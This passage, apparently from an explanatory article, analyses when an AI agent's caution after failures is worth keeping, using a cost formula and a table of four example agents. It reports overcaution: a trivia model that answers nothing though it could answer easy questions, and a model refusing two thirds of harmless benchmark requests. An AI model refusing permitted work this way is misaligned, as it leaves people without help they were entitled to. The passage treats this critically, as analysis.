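**Reversibility** determines how to count the other three. If failures cost only points, designers can compare the cost of a test with what the agent might gain. Let q be the chance that the agent is now good enough, G its gain per attempt if it is, and N the number of attempts it has left. Let L be its loss per attempt if it is not good enough, and n the number of attempts in the test. A test is worthwhile when

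q × G × N > (1 − q) × L × n

The earlier agent with a penalty weight of 4 gains an average of 0.5 points per attempt at 90% success and loses an average of 2.5 at 30%. Twenty attempts are almost always enough to tell these two levels apart, but an agent that is still a beginner would lose an average of 50 points making them. The test is worthwhile if the chance that the agent has become skilled is above 9% with 1,000 attempts left, or above 50% with 100 left.

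A longer future favours another try only if the agent can survive a failure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent can act well, and that doing so would raise all its future reward by 10%. If testing this could end all future reward, the test is worthwhile only if the risk of that is below about 5%. This limit is the same however long the future is, because a longer future increases the possible gain and the possible loss in the same proportion. If a failure would injure somebody, the decision should not be based on the agent's reward.

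Early failures are less informative if the agent has since improved through other tasks or a separate training phase, but designers shouldn't assume that it has. An agent that has stopped acting has usually stopped improving too, so those failures may still reflect its ability accurately. Whether it should try again then depends on whether practice would help, as in Kudinova's analysis. Designers can sometimes measure skill without waiting for the agent to act, as Che and colleagues did when they forced the silent trivia model to answer.

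The value an agent loses by not acting is easy to overlook because inaction produces no visible accidents. A check that slightly reduces reward is worth keeping if it helps prevent the agent from deleting a customer's data. Refusing two thirds of the harmless requests on a benchmark loses far more value, and DCR shows that most of those refusals were unnecessary. Designers can also keep only some of an agent's caution. MICE limits it to situations that resemble past failures, and OpenAI's reward allows a partial answer.

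Practicing in a simulator, on a copy of the data or with a mentor can make otherwise irreversible failures reversible. The agent can then gain the experience it lacks at little risk, although the skill still has to carry over to the real task.

| Agent | Can a failure be undone? | Has its skill changed? | What does caution give up? | Can it practise safely? | Keep the caution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
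| Simulated hand that stops moving | Yes, by restarting | Probably not, since it stopped practising | Most of the reward for turning the pen | Yes | No, during training |
| Trivia model that answers nothing | Yes, when a program grades the answers | It could answer the easy questions all along | About 0.7–0.8 points per easy question | Yes | No, on easy questions |
| Learner that failed twice with a risky option | Yes | No | Possibly a better option, but usually nothing | No | Yes, if it values the future little |
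| Agent that checks before deleting files | Often not | Irrelevant if the hazard is hidden | A little reward per task | Yes, on a copy | Yes |

The motionless hand would need a different solution if it were on a real robot handling a fragile object. Its designers could still let it fail freely in simulation, then tighten the limit before it touches anything breakable.
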